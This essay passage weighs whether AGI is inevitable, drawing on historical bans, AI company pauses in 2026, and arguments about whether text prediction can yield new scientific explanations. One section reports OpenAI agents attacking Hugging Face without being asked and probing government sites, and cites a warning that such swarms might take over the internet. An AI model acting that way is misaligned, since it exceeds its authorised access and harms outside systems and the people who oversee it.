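Altman's claim fits history poorly. Grace observes that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, including some of great value. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even when nobody objects to a technology, the incentives to develop it can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI is less likely to be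 neglected in this way, because companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

Human reproductive cloning is one of the clearest cases of refusal. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, many countries banned the cloning of people, even without a global treaty. National laws and the disgust of other scientists keep people from doing it. Grace notes that governments have also done almost nothing to pursue the genetic modification of humans, though it might make their countries more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison. But the temptation is smaller than with AGI. Sharpe points out that a cloned child takes many years to grow up, so anyone who defects must wait a long time for any advantage, while an AI developer can sell a new model within months.

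States gave up something of military use when they renounced biological weapons. The United States halted its offensive programme on its own, and a convention banning development and stockpiling took effect in 1975. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme, Biopreparat. A ban on AGI would also be hard to verify, because the same chips and methods serve harmless and dangerous projects alike. It would be less tolerant of cheating too, since AGI would still be built if one country refused to give it up, whereas a biological weapons ban that all but one country obeys still leaves the world with far fewer weapons.

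The third precedent, the partial test ban of 1963, shows that rival superpowers can keep an agreement. Public anger over radioactive fallout drove it, and fallout also made violations easy to detect. However, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little, because they could still test underground, and the arms race continued. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere. An agreement on AI might likewise fail to slow development if, for instance, it limited the size of training runs and developers found other ways to build equally capable systems.

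Sharpe admits most of these weaknesses and adds that many of the successful agreements date from about 1963 to 1975, when conditions for cooperation may have been unusually good. He still concludes that inevitability is a choice. The precedents support the more limited conclusion that people can refuse a technology, sometimes for decades and without a world government, but in these three cases they did not have to turn down the prospect of both large profits and a decisive military advantage.

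### What companies and governments did in 2026

The competition argument appeared in company policy in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Alpha reasons the same way in either table when it expects Beta to build.

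OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop training, though only briefly. In July, a swarm of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Within a week of that date, it began to release GPT-6 Astra. In September, it paused again, halting the training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

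Amodei drew a wider lesson from the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a similar swarm with greater abilities might take over the internet within 6–12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now wanted companies to slow down but not stop. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. An open letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, has the same name as the plan.

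Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse, but a company could still build AGI without releasing it.

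Neither government with the power to impose a slowdown wanted one. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help them avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other is training a more powerful model, so it does little to give them the confidence they would need to stop.

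Anthropic acted again on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that a new model would have to wait 14 days before helping to improve later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's first pause, because Anthropic acted in advance and gave up some of its competitive position. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Competitors did not wait either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

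Verification has also fallen short. Amodei says evaluators with employee-like access are the key to checking any promise to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs have let evaluators in but withheld some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators in American companies also cannot tell Washington what Chinese companies are doing.

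### Delaying AGI and preventing it

The restraint developers showed in 2026 was almost all delay. A delay of six weeks is about a third of the four months that models have recently taken to double their time horizons. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

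Only the first is about competition. The other two would apply even if every developer in the world agreed to stop, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he keeps Anthropic building only because he doubts that the others would stop. Otherwise, he wants to build AGI even without competition.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which they call too powerful for humans to control. Altman and Brockman proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A limit set above human ability would leave AGI legal.

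Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* proposes an earlier limit. As Sharpe summarises it, developers may build AI that is autonomous, general or intelligent, or any two of these, but should avoid combining all three. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is only intelligent, and a self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous. Such tools could provide much of what people want from AGI and so weaken the incentive to build it. But Sharpe's example of AI that is intelligent and general but not autonomous was the language model of 2025, and developers have since turned language models into agents that work for hours on their own. Aguirre's closing chapter would leave later generations free to go further once they had strong safety guarantees and had held a global discussion.

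Preventing AGI is much harder than delaying it because prevention has to keep succeeding. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing every year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and is certain to collapse eventually. This may be the best case for calling AGI inevitable in the long run, but it assumes that the annual risk never falls. If a ban has a 10% chance of failing in its first decade, 5% in the second, and half the previous decade's chance in each decade after that, the chance that it never fails is about 81%. Refusal could become easier as inspection improves and people grow used to the ban, or harder as chips become cheaper and the methods better known. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger. Grace complains that people often treat any delay short of forever as worthless, when a few extra years might be enough to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

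Predicting that a moratorium will fail can also help to make it fail. Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI, argues in her comment on Sharpe's essay that calling a moratorium unrealistic weakens the people negotiating for one and makes it less realistic. Her point holds in the second of Grace's games, where Alpha stops only if it is more than 80% sure that Beta will stop. If both developers are convinced that the other will build, both will build, though they would have preferred to stop. In the first game, such predictions make no difference because each developer gains by building whatever the other does. Shulman replies that campaigners must also plan for failure and avoid measures that would do great harm if the wider agreement never comes.

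## The argument that predicting text is enough

Competition can produce AGI only if some competitor has a method that works. Many people think the leading companies already have one, because a model that could predict everything people write would need every ability people use to write it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made this argument to Jensen Huang in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an edited transcript, includes his best-known example. A detective novel has a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts such words, the better it understands the book.

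Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". The culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel depends on what the characters wanted and did, so a model that represents those causes will predict it better than one that only represents which words tend to occur together. OpenAI had seen a small example of this before it built its first GPT model. Its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Later in the conversation, which *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023) transcribes at greater length, Sutskever noted that models trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. They would learn this faster from images, but he thought enough text could make up for much of what they cannot see.

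Sutskever argued in 2023 that a model that learns from human writing could become better than the writers. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the opposite view to him, he said that a network that modelled ordinary people well enough could extrapolate to what someone with far greater insight would do.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that text, including its mistakes, can be harder to predict than to write. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", a person chooses two primes and multiplies them. To predict the rest of the line, a model that has read only "8633" must factor the number, which is harder, and for very large primes nobody knows a practical way to do it. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to run the experiment and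 report what happened, while a perfect predictor would need to know the outcome from the description of the method.

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected that nobody can compare the difficulty of two tasks without saying how well each must be done. People also face tasks that no one performs perfectly, such as predicting what they are about to see. Yudkowsky accepted a weaker reading, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That is enough to show that learning from human writing does not limit a model to human ability. But the objective may also reward things that no model will ever do, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT was obviously not going to factor large primes.

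### Prediction as compression

The theory behind these arguments is much older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's work on coding in 1948 to the Hutter Prize, which offers money for compressing Wikipedia. If a model assigns probability p to a symbol, a computer can store that symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits. The pretraining loss measures the same quantity, so a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it.

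*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, called arithmetic coding. An encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first words in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the model gave the actual first word a probability of 1/2, that word gets half the line. The encoder then divides this half among the possible second words. If the actual second word had a probability of 1/4, it gets an eighth of the whole line. Three binary digits are enough to identify that eighth, one for the first word and two for the second. At the end of the text, the encoder stores a single number from the final stretch. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every word. The overhead is at most two bits for the whole message.

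Sutskever's intuition was that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Delétang and colleagues found some support for this. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned mainly from text, compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth. The image format PNG compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%. A much smaller model that had learned only from Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the photographs. The larger model had evidently learned something about patterns in general, or at least how to pick up a new pattern from a short stretch of data.

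These figures leave out the model's weights, which the decoder also needs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a strict count would include them. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the test data took up one, so the compressed version would be about 140 times as large as the original. The size of the weights matters less relative to the terabytes of text on which developers train such models. But a model with that much storage can lower its loss by memorising text, without finding any underlying patterns.

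### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described how an ideal predictor would weigh rules against memorised facts. The predictor gives every program that could make predictions a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It multiplies this weight by the probability the program gave to the data so far, then uses the resulting weights to average the programs' predictions.

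Suppose we record once a second whether a lamp is on, and the record runs on, on, off, on, on, off, and so on. One program contains the rule for this pattern and is, say, 50 bits long. Another lists the record itself, which takes 20 bits of instructions plus one bit for every second, and treats whatever comes next as a coin toss. After 10 seconds the list is 30 bits long and outweighs the rule by 2^20, or about a million to one. After 30 seconds they are equal. After 100 seconds the list is 120 bits long, so the rule outweighs it by 2^70, or about 10^21 to one.

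Delétang and colleagues give the general guarantee. For any program q of length L, and any data,

loss of the ideal predictor ≤ loss of q + L

The rule for the lamp is never wrong, so its loss is zero, and the ideal predictor's total loss can't exceed 50 bits however long the record gets. Its errors must therefore shrink toward zero. The same is true of any source a computer could imitate, with the length of the shortest accurate program in place of 50. The most precise version of the argument for prediction applies this result to human writing. Writing comes from human thinking, so if the brain is computable, an ideal predictor with enough text would eventually predict as well as a program that reproduced the thinking.

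No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because that would require determining which programs will eventually produce a prediction and which will run forever without one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Pretraining is at best a rough substitute. It adjusts the weights of one fixed calculation a little at a time and may never come near the shortest program. The guarantee also weakens as the source gets more complicated. If the shortest program that writes as people do were a trillion bits long, the ideal predictor could waste up to a trillion bits before it matched that program.

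### When the text contains the steps

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some training text from which even a very simple next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. His simplest predictors are linear, which means they score each possible next token by adding up a fixed number of points for each token already written, then choose the highest-scoring one.

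Such a predictor can't work out in one step whether a staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If either switch alone adds enough points for the answer "on", both together add even more, so the predictor will wrongly answer "on" when both are up. But it can first write down whether both switches are up, because that takes only addition. Then it gives one point for each raised switch, subtracts two if it has written that both are up, and answers "on" if one point remains.

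Any computer program breaks down into very simple steps. If the training text spells out every step, the predictor only has to learn one easy step at a time, and its own output serves as its memory. The text may have to be long, but its length grows only moderately with the program's running time.

Including intermediate steps in the training text can make a problem much easier to learn. One example is the problem of telling whether a row of n zeros and ones has an odd number of ones in certain positions, when the model isn't told which positions count. To learn this from rows and answers alone, the usual training methods need on the order of 2^n steps, which is about 10^15 for a row of 50. Malach showed that the problem becomes easy when the text also includes intermediate results, whose number grows only with the logarithm of n. But whoever writes those results must already know which positions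 count, which is what the model was supposed to learn.

His general proof has the same feature, since it produces the training text by simulating the program that the predictor is supposed to learn. Malach concludes that if some computer program could be AGI, a simple next-token predictor could in theory become AGI too, given the right data. But the only method in the proof for producing this data is to run the AGI and record what it does. Malach acknowledges that such data may be "costly, or even impossible" to acquire.

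When people do know the steps, including them in the training examples helps a great deal. Malach trained a network to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out every step of a method people have known for centuries. The network lacked attention, the mechanism that lets current language models relate distant parts of a text, but it got exactly the right answer on 96.9% of problems it had not seen. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier test.

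### Shortcuts and missing steps

In the detective novel, too, a model could predict the text quite well without working out who did it. If it gives six suspects equal probability, its loss on the right name is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A model that has learned from other novels that the culprit is often the least suspicious character might give the right name a probability of 1/2, which reduces the loss to 1 bit. Solving the mystery would remove only that last bit, in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If the training text includes a review that gives away the ending, the model can memorize the name instead.

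Defenders of prediction can reply that keeping track of motives and lies helps a model predict far more than the last page. It slightly improves predictions of many tokens in many books, and once a model has learned the simple shortcuts, these small improvements are the only ones left to make. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that training will find them. Controlled experiments are needed to determine which shortcuts models take in practice.

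Written text also tends to record the results of thinking and leave out the process. A mathematician publishes the proof that worked and throws away the failed attempts. Yudkowsky notes that people spend hours or days writing text that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of calculation steps for each. He offers this as a reason why the task demands so much intelligence, but it is at least as good a reason to expect that a model will fail to learn how the author reached the result. Some text does show the author's reasoning, such as solutions to exam problems and long arguments on programming forums, but perhaps nobody has ever written down how a scientist came to think of a new theory. Deutsch would go further and deny that any process of learning from data could supply that step.

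The usual reply is that models no longer depend on people to write the steps, because reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning they write themselves when it leads to correct answers. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning mainly when they were not allowed to "think out loud", and that dedicated training would help. The reasoning models that followed proved him right. Reinforcement learning relaxes Malach's condition considerably, because developers now need only a way to check answers, and the model can find the steps itself.

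The model still has to find a correct path occasionally. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If pretraining has raised the chance to 90% a step, about 12% of attempts succeed, which gives reinforcement learning many successes to reinforce.

The score also gives a model little information to learn from. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single grade, as Sutskever explained to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He thinks developers could speed up learning with value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. Developers would still need a way to grade a new explanation, which people may have to criticise and test for years before they know whether it is any good.

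### Sutskever's change of view

Sutskever now says that more of the same training will not be enough. He was never as sure of the method as the detective example might suggest. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he predicted that it would go "really, really far", but he thought AGI would quite likely take a somewhat different form. He also expected the data to run out one day.

He said so more forcefully in December 2024, telling the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the data does not, because "we have but one internet".

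In his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he raised a deeper problem than the supply of text: models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and solves every known problem. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. In his view, this comparison helps to explain how models can excel in hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and afterwards bring back the first. Because models generalize so poorly, he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from larger models and more data, and said that it was now an age of research again.

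Two days after reporting the interview, The Decoder updated *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) with a clarification Sutskever had posted on X. He wrote that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

In saying this, he did not retract the link between prediction and understanding. In the same interview he described pretraining data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". He no longer thinks that more scale alone will close the gap with people, and the lamp example suggests why the theory never implied that it would. Solomonoff's predictor settles on the rule soon after the list becomes longer than the rule. A model that needs thousands of times as much practice as a person has probably learned something longer and less general, so we can infer little about it from the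 guarantees for the ideal predictor.

Sutskever thinks machines can learn as efficiently as people, since people show that it is possible, but he won't say publicly how. He also has a commercial interest in new ideas mattering more than scale, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has less computing power than its largest rivals. But he already had doubts at OpenAI, where he stood to gain if scale mattered more.

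His clarification has held up so far, since Epoch's index has kept rising at about its earlier pace. But that is weak evidence about what prediction can do by itself, because by late 2025 Sutskever had heard that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

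## The argument that prediction cannot produce new explanations

Sutskever thinks scaling alone will leave something important missing, but he expects people to find a way for machines to learn as well as humans do. Other critics think people never learned their explanations from data, so better learning from data would not be enough.

This idea comes from Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science. He held that scientists guess their theories and then criticise them, and that nobody derives a theory from observations. Deutsch quotes him in the version of "Creative Blocks" on the Oxford Martin School's website as saying that "there is no such thing as instruction from without". According to Popper, people instead use "trial and the elimination of error". Observations matter at the criticism stage, where they can show that a guess is wrong.

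### Why updating on evidence is not enough

Every one of the thousands of calendars Deutsch had seen showed a year beginning with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when the year began with 20. He takes this as evidence that people don't form expectations by extending patterns. Commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* thought the example unfair to statistical methods. A learner that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no reason to expect 2000, but one that has seen every year since 1900 can notice that after a 9, the digit returns to 0 and the digit to its left goes up by one. In the case of calendars, this reply correctly rejects the premise that learning from data means expecting whatever has always happened.

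Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, has a better argument. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, can only adjust or choose among the guesses one already has. Take the kitchen lights that dim at seven. Suppose the householder has thought of two causes, the neighbour's car charger and a loose cable, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Then the lights dim while the neighbour is away. She thinks this had a 1% chance of happening if the charger is to blame and a 10% chance if the cable is. The rule multiplies each old probability by the chance of the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

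P(cable | evidence) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

She is now 91% sure of the cable. But the real cause may be the street lamps, which come on at seven and which she has never considered. If she had kept some probability for "something else", she would have known that her list might be incomplete, but not what to add to it.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this problem because the right theory is on its list of programs from the beginning, so nobody has to invent it. This contradicts Deutsch's premise that a learner begins with only a few guesses. But no computer can run that predictor. Any real system needs a way to find the few theories worth considering, and Deutsch thinks nobody knows how to program that.

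### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people universal explainers. He means that they can create new explanations, and that any explanation one such mind can reach, every other can reach too, given enough speed and memory. He regards thinking as a kind of computation, so the second claim follows from the universality of computation. It implies that a human brain can think anything that an AGI can.

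He considers this ability different in kind from anything other animals or present programs can do. Since humans have it and apes don't, he infers that the recipe for it is in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that AGI may need only one more idea. One commenter on the forum thread pointed out that if intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have the first three, then D may be small, but programmers who discovered only D would still lack most of what they need.

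Deutsch also argues that programmers can't specify the ability they want. Someone writing a program to convert temperatures can say which outputs are correct. But if the program has to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies, the programmers can list only explanations they have already thought of, and none of those would be new. In 2019 Deutsch concluded that, in practice, developers of AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

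Chess engines illustrate Deutsch's point, since they improved by narrowing their search more and more to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or to invent a different game. Deutsch sees objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and revises along the way. His argument therefore applies to both stages of training a language model, since pretraining minimises a fixed loss and reinforcement learning maximises a score.

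But his own account of human origins gives his opponents an argument. He thinks evolution can't have favoured early people for innovating, because they hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks it favoured them for copying their elders. He also argues that nobody can copy an unfamiliar, complicated behaviour, such as making a fire, without guessing what each step is for. On this account, selection for faithful imitation produced minds that can explain anything, and pretraining also selects for faithful imitation, though of text.

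Deutsch could reply that a model trained on trillions of words can imitate in shallower ways, as he thinks apes do. That may be true, but experiments can investigate what a particular kind of training finds, and the reply would no longer be an argument that training toward imitation can't lead to explanation. Evolution also produced explainers without a specification of one. When Deutsch considers evolving an AGI in a virtual world, he objects mainly that a successful experiment would cause vast suffering, and he doesn't claim that it would have to fail.

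### Guessing and checking by machine

One of the commenters proposed a program that would guess and criticise by generating random hypotheses, working out what they imply, discarding those that conflict with the data, and designing tests for the rest. This proposal denies the premise that programmers must know the acceptable explanations in advance, since they would need only a way to reject bad ones. Deutsch accepts that people will probably recognise an AGI when they see one, but he doesn't think this partial ability will help anyone to create it.

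Random guessing would take far too long. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2^100 strings of that length, or about 10^30, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The commenter answered that creativity is a search guided by experience of similar problems. Another commenter called this "correct, but not helpful", because nobody had a good way to search among concepts.

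The argument predates large language models, which can make guesses guided by much of what people have written. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right theory on each attempt, it will need a million attempts on average. Combined with a checker that rejects the failures, it would be part of a system that carries out conjecture and criticism. It is also hard to argue that any theory is out of reach in principle, because a model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero. Unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, any theory that people can write down has some chance of appearing. But if that chance is 10^-30, the model is of no more practical use than random strings. The disagreement is then about how much probability training gives to good explanations that nobody has written.

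The checker has to be good too. In mathematics, Lean can check every step of a proof. A program can also compare a theory of dark matter with existing observations, but many bad theories would pass that test. Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning its details can't be changed without spoiling it. The checker would have to judge this or something like it. If it wrongly accepted one bad theory in a hundred, a million guesses would leave physicists with about 10,000 bad theories to examine along with the good one.

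### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that a present-day language model with the knowledge Einstein had available could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

Zahavy takes his framework from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. The mind jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. It then deduces consequences from the axioms and compares them with experience.

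Zahavy thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity and then the orbit of Mercury. It might even have avoided an error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. A program could have found the faulty assumption by systematically trying different sets of assumptions. But deduction can't supply the axioms it starts from.

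Zahavy argues that induction could not have supplied them either, because a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory. The theory distinguishes the mass that makes a body hard to push from the mass on which gravity pulls. All bodies fall alike only if the two are equal, and experiments had confirmed their equality to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun was moving faster than the theory predicted, by 43 seconds of arc per century, or about 1/84 of a degree.

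This small error also had an easy repair. Astronomers supposed that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Zahavy writes that an AI driven by compression "might prefer" such a patch to a new geometry of space and time. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* goes further and says his argument implies that the system would have added the planet. Either version shows only that the system would have done as well as the astronomers. Their guess was reasonable, because in 1846 astronomers had found Neptune close to where calculations from Uranus's irregular motion had placed it. The same kind of inference was wrong about Vulcan, and only observation could tell the two cases apart.

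That leaves abduction, which Zahavy divides into two levels, according to The Decoder. Ordinary abduction picks the most plausible cause from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, and Zahavy accepts that language models can do this. In manipulative abduction, a person experiments with an imagined situation to invent a cause that nobody yet has words for. He thinks scientific invention requires this, and that language models can't do it.

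In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that is accelerating through empty space. When she lets go of a hammer and a coin, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so to her they seem to have fallen at the same rate. She cannot tell from inside the box whether it is accelerating or standing on a planet. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same phenomenon, and he built his theory on this equivalence principle.

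### Whether Einstein had anything to go on

Zahavy's argument assumes that a learner has nothing to guide it unless its predictions fail, but his own account of the history suggests that a conflict between theories can also guide it. Einstein was troubled that gravity acts across empty space in Newton's theory, while electric and magnetic forces work through fields in Maxwell's. Zahavy thinks a model could find contradictions in the scientific literature much as it finds bugs in code, though he rightly adds that finding an error is different from fixing it. Still, a model that found this contradiction would have had a reason to look for a new theory even though Newton's predictions were accurate.

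A preference for simple theories could also have favoured general relativity without new data. Newton's theory would work equally well if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass had some other value, so in that theory it is a coincidence that the ratio is 1 to about nine decimal places. A program needs about 30 bits (log₂(10^9)) to store the ratio as a measured number. General relativity saves those bits because the equality is built in. Solomonoff's predictor would therefore raise general relativity's weight relative to that of Newton's theory by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion.

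But a program could also save most of those bits by keeping Newton's theory and adding the rule that the two masses are always equal, which takes very little space. Simplicity would then be a reason to prefer general relativity only if it saved more bits elsewhere than its extra mathematics required.

Zahavy replies to this appeal to simplicity that a theory's simplicity is often visible only in retrospect. Einstein's search went through abandoned ideas and wrong equations, and curved geometry makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. This is a serious problem for a method that changes one theory in small steps and requires each step to be an improvement. It is less of a problem for a system that samples complete theories and compares them afterwards, because the system doesn't have to go through worse theories to reach a better one. Such a system still needs a reasonable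 chance of sampling the right theory, and neither Zahavy's history nor the replies to it give an estimate of that chance.

### Learning from simulated experience

Zahavy thinks Einstein relied on the remembered feeling of weight, which a language model has never had. As evidence, he quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. As a remedy, he proposes a world model that an AI can act in. Google's video generator Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training videos. Genie, another Google system, lets an AI intervene in the scene. Zahavy hopes that later versions will be physically consistent enough for an AI to cut the cable of a lift and observe what happens inside.

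It is not clear what the AI would learn from this. A simulator can show only what follows from its rules, whether programmers wrote them or training produced them. If the AI cut the cable, loose objects in the lift would float, but Newton's theory predicts that too. Einstein's contribution was to treat the match between gravity and acceleration as a principle, and the AI would still have to take that step itself. People can also follow the argument about the box from a written description. Perhaps only a thinker with a body could come up with it first, but the evidence for that is mostly Einstein's own report of how he thought. Zahavy limits the proposal to physics, and suggests that in mathematics abstract structures might take the place of sense experience.

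Einstein's guesses also drew on what he had learned. *LLMs Can’t Jump and They Shouldn’t Have To* (2026) notes that he reviewed patent applications for ways to synchronise distant clocks while working at the Swiss patent office from 1902 to 1909. His 1905 paper on special relativity depends on what it means for two distant clocks to show the same time. Historians disagree about how much the patents contributed, and the example concerns special relativity, not his later general theory. Still, it counts against the premise that human conjectures come from outside what people have learned. Deutsch can accept this, since he allows that a thinker adapts ideas from other interests and denies only that the new theory follows from the old material.

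### The evidence against flight

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI systems can't go beyond their evidence because they fit their beliefs to it. Their main example is the aeroplane, which a learner confined to the evidence of the time would have judged impossible. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that humans could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in human flight. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting it in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

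Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible" in a 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. They think new knowledge depends on it, because people whose beliefs go beyond the evidence look for evidence that doesn't exist yet. The Wrights divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had considered the weight of birds, but the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They obtained Lilienthal's records, built a wind tunnel, and found that some of his figures for lift were too high.

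This history supports the claim that data don't come labelled as relevant, since LeConte and the Wrights both studied birds. It doesn't show that a learner has to believe an idea against the evidence to investigate it. Suppose the evidence gives flight a 5% chance, an attempt takes 1 unit of resources, and success is worth 100. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4, so it makes sense to try even though failure is likely. Small experiments in a wind tunnel reduce the resources at risk.

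Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have also ignored the evidence against their ideas. The Wrights had a theory they could test piece by piece, and a model connected to a laboratory could in principle do the same. Felin and Holweg's argument is more persuasive about a model that has only text and cannot run experiments. They based their claim that models don't really reason partly on how badly the models of the time handled slightly reworded puzzles, and they allow in a footnote that future systems might be different.

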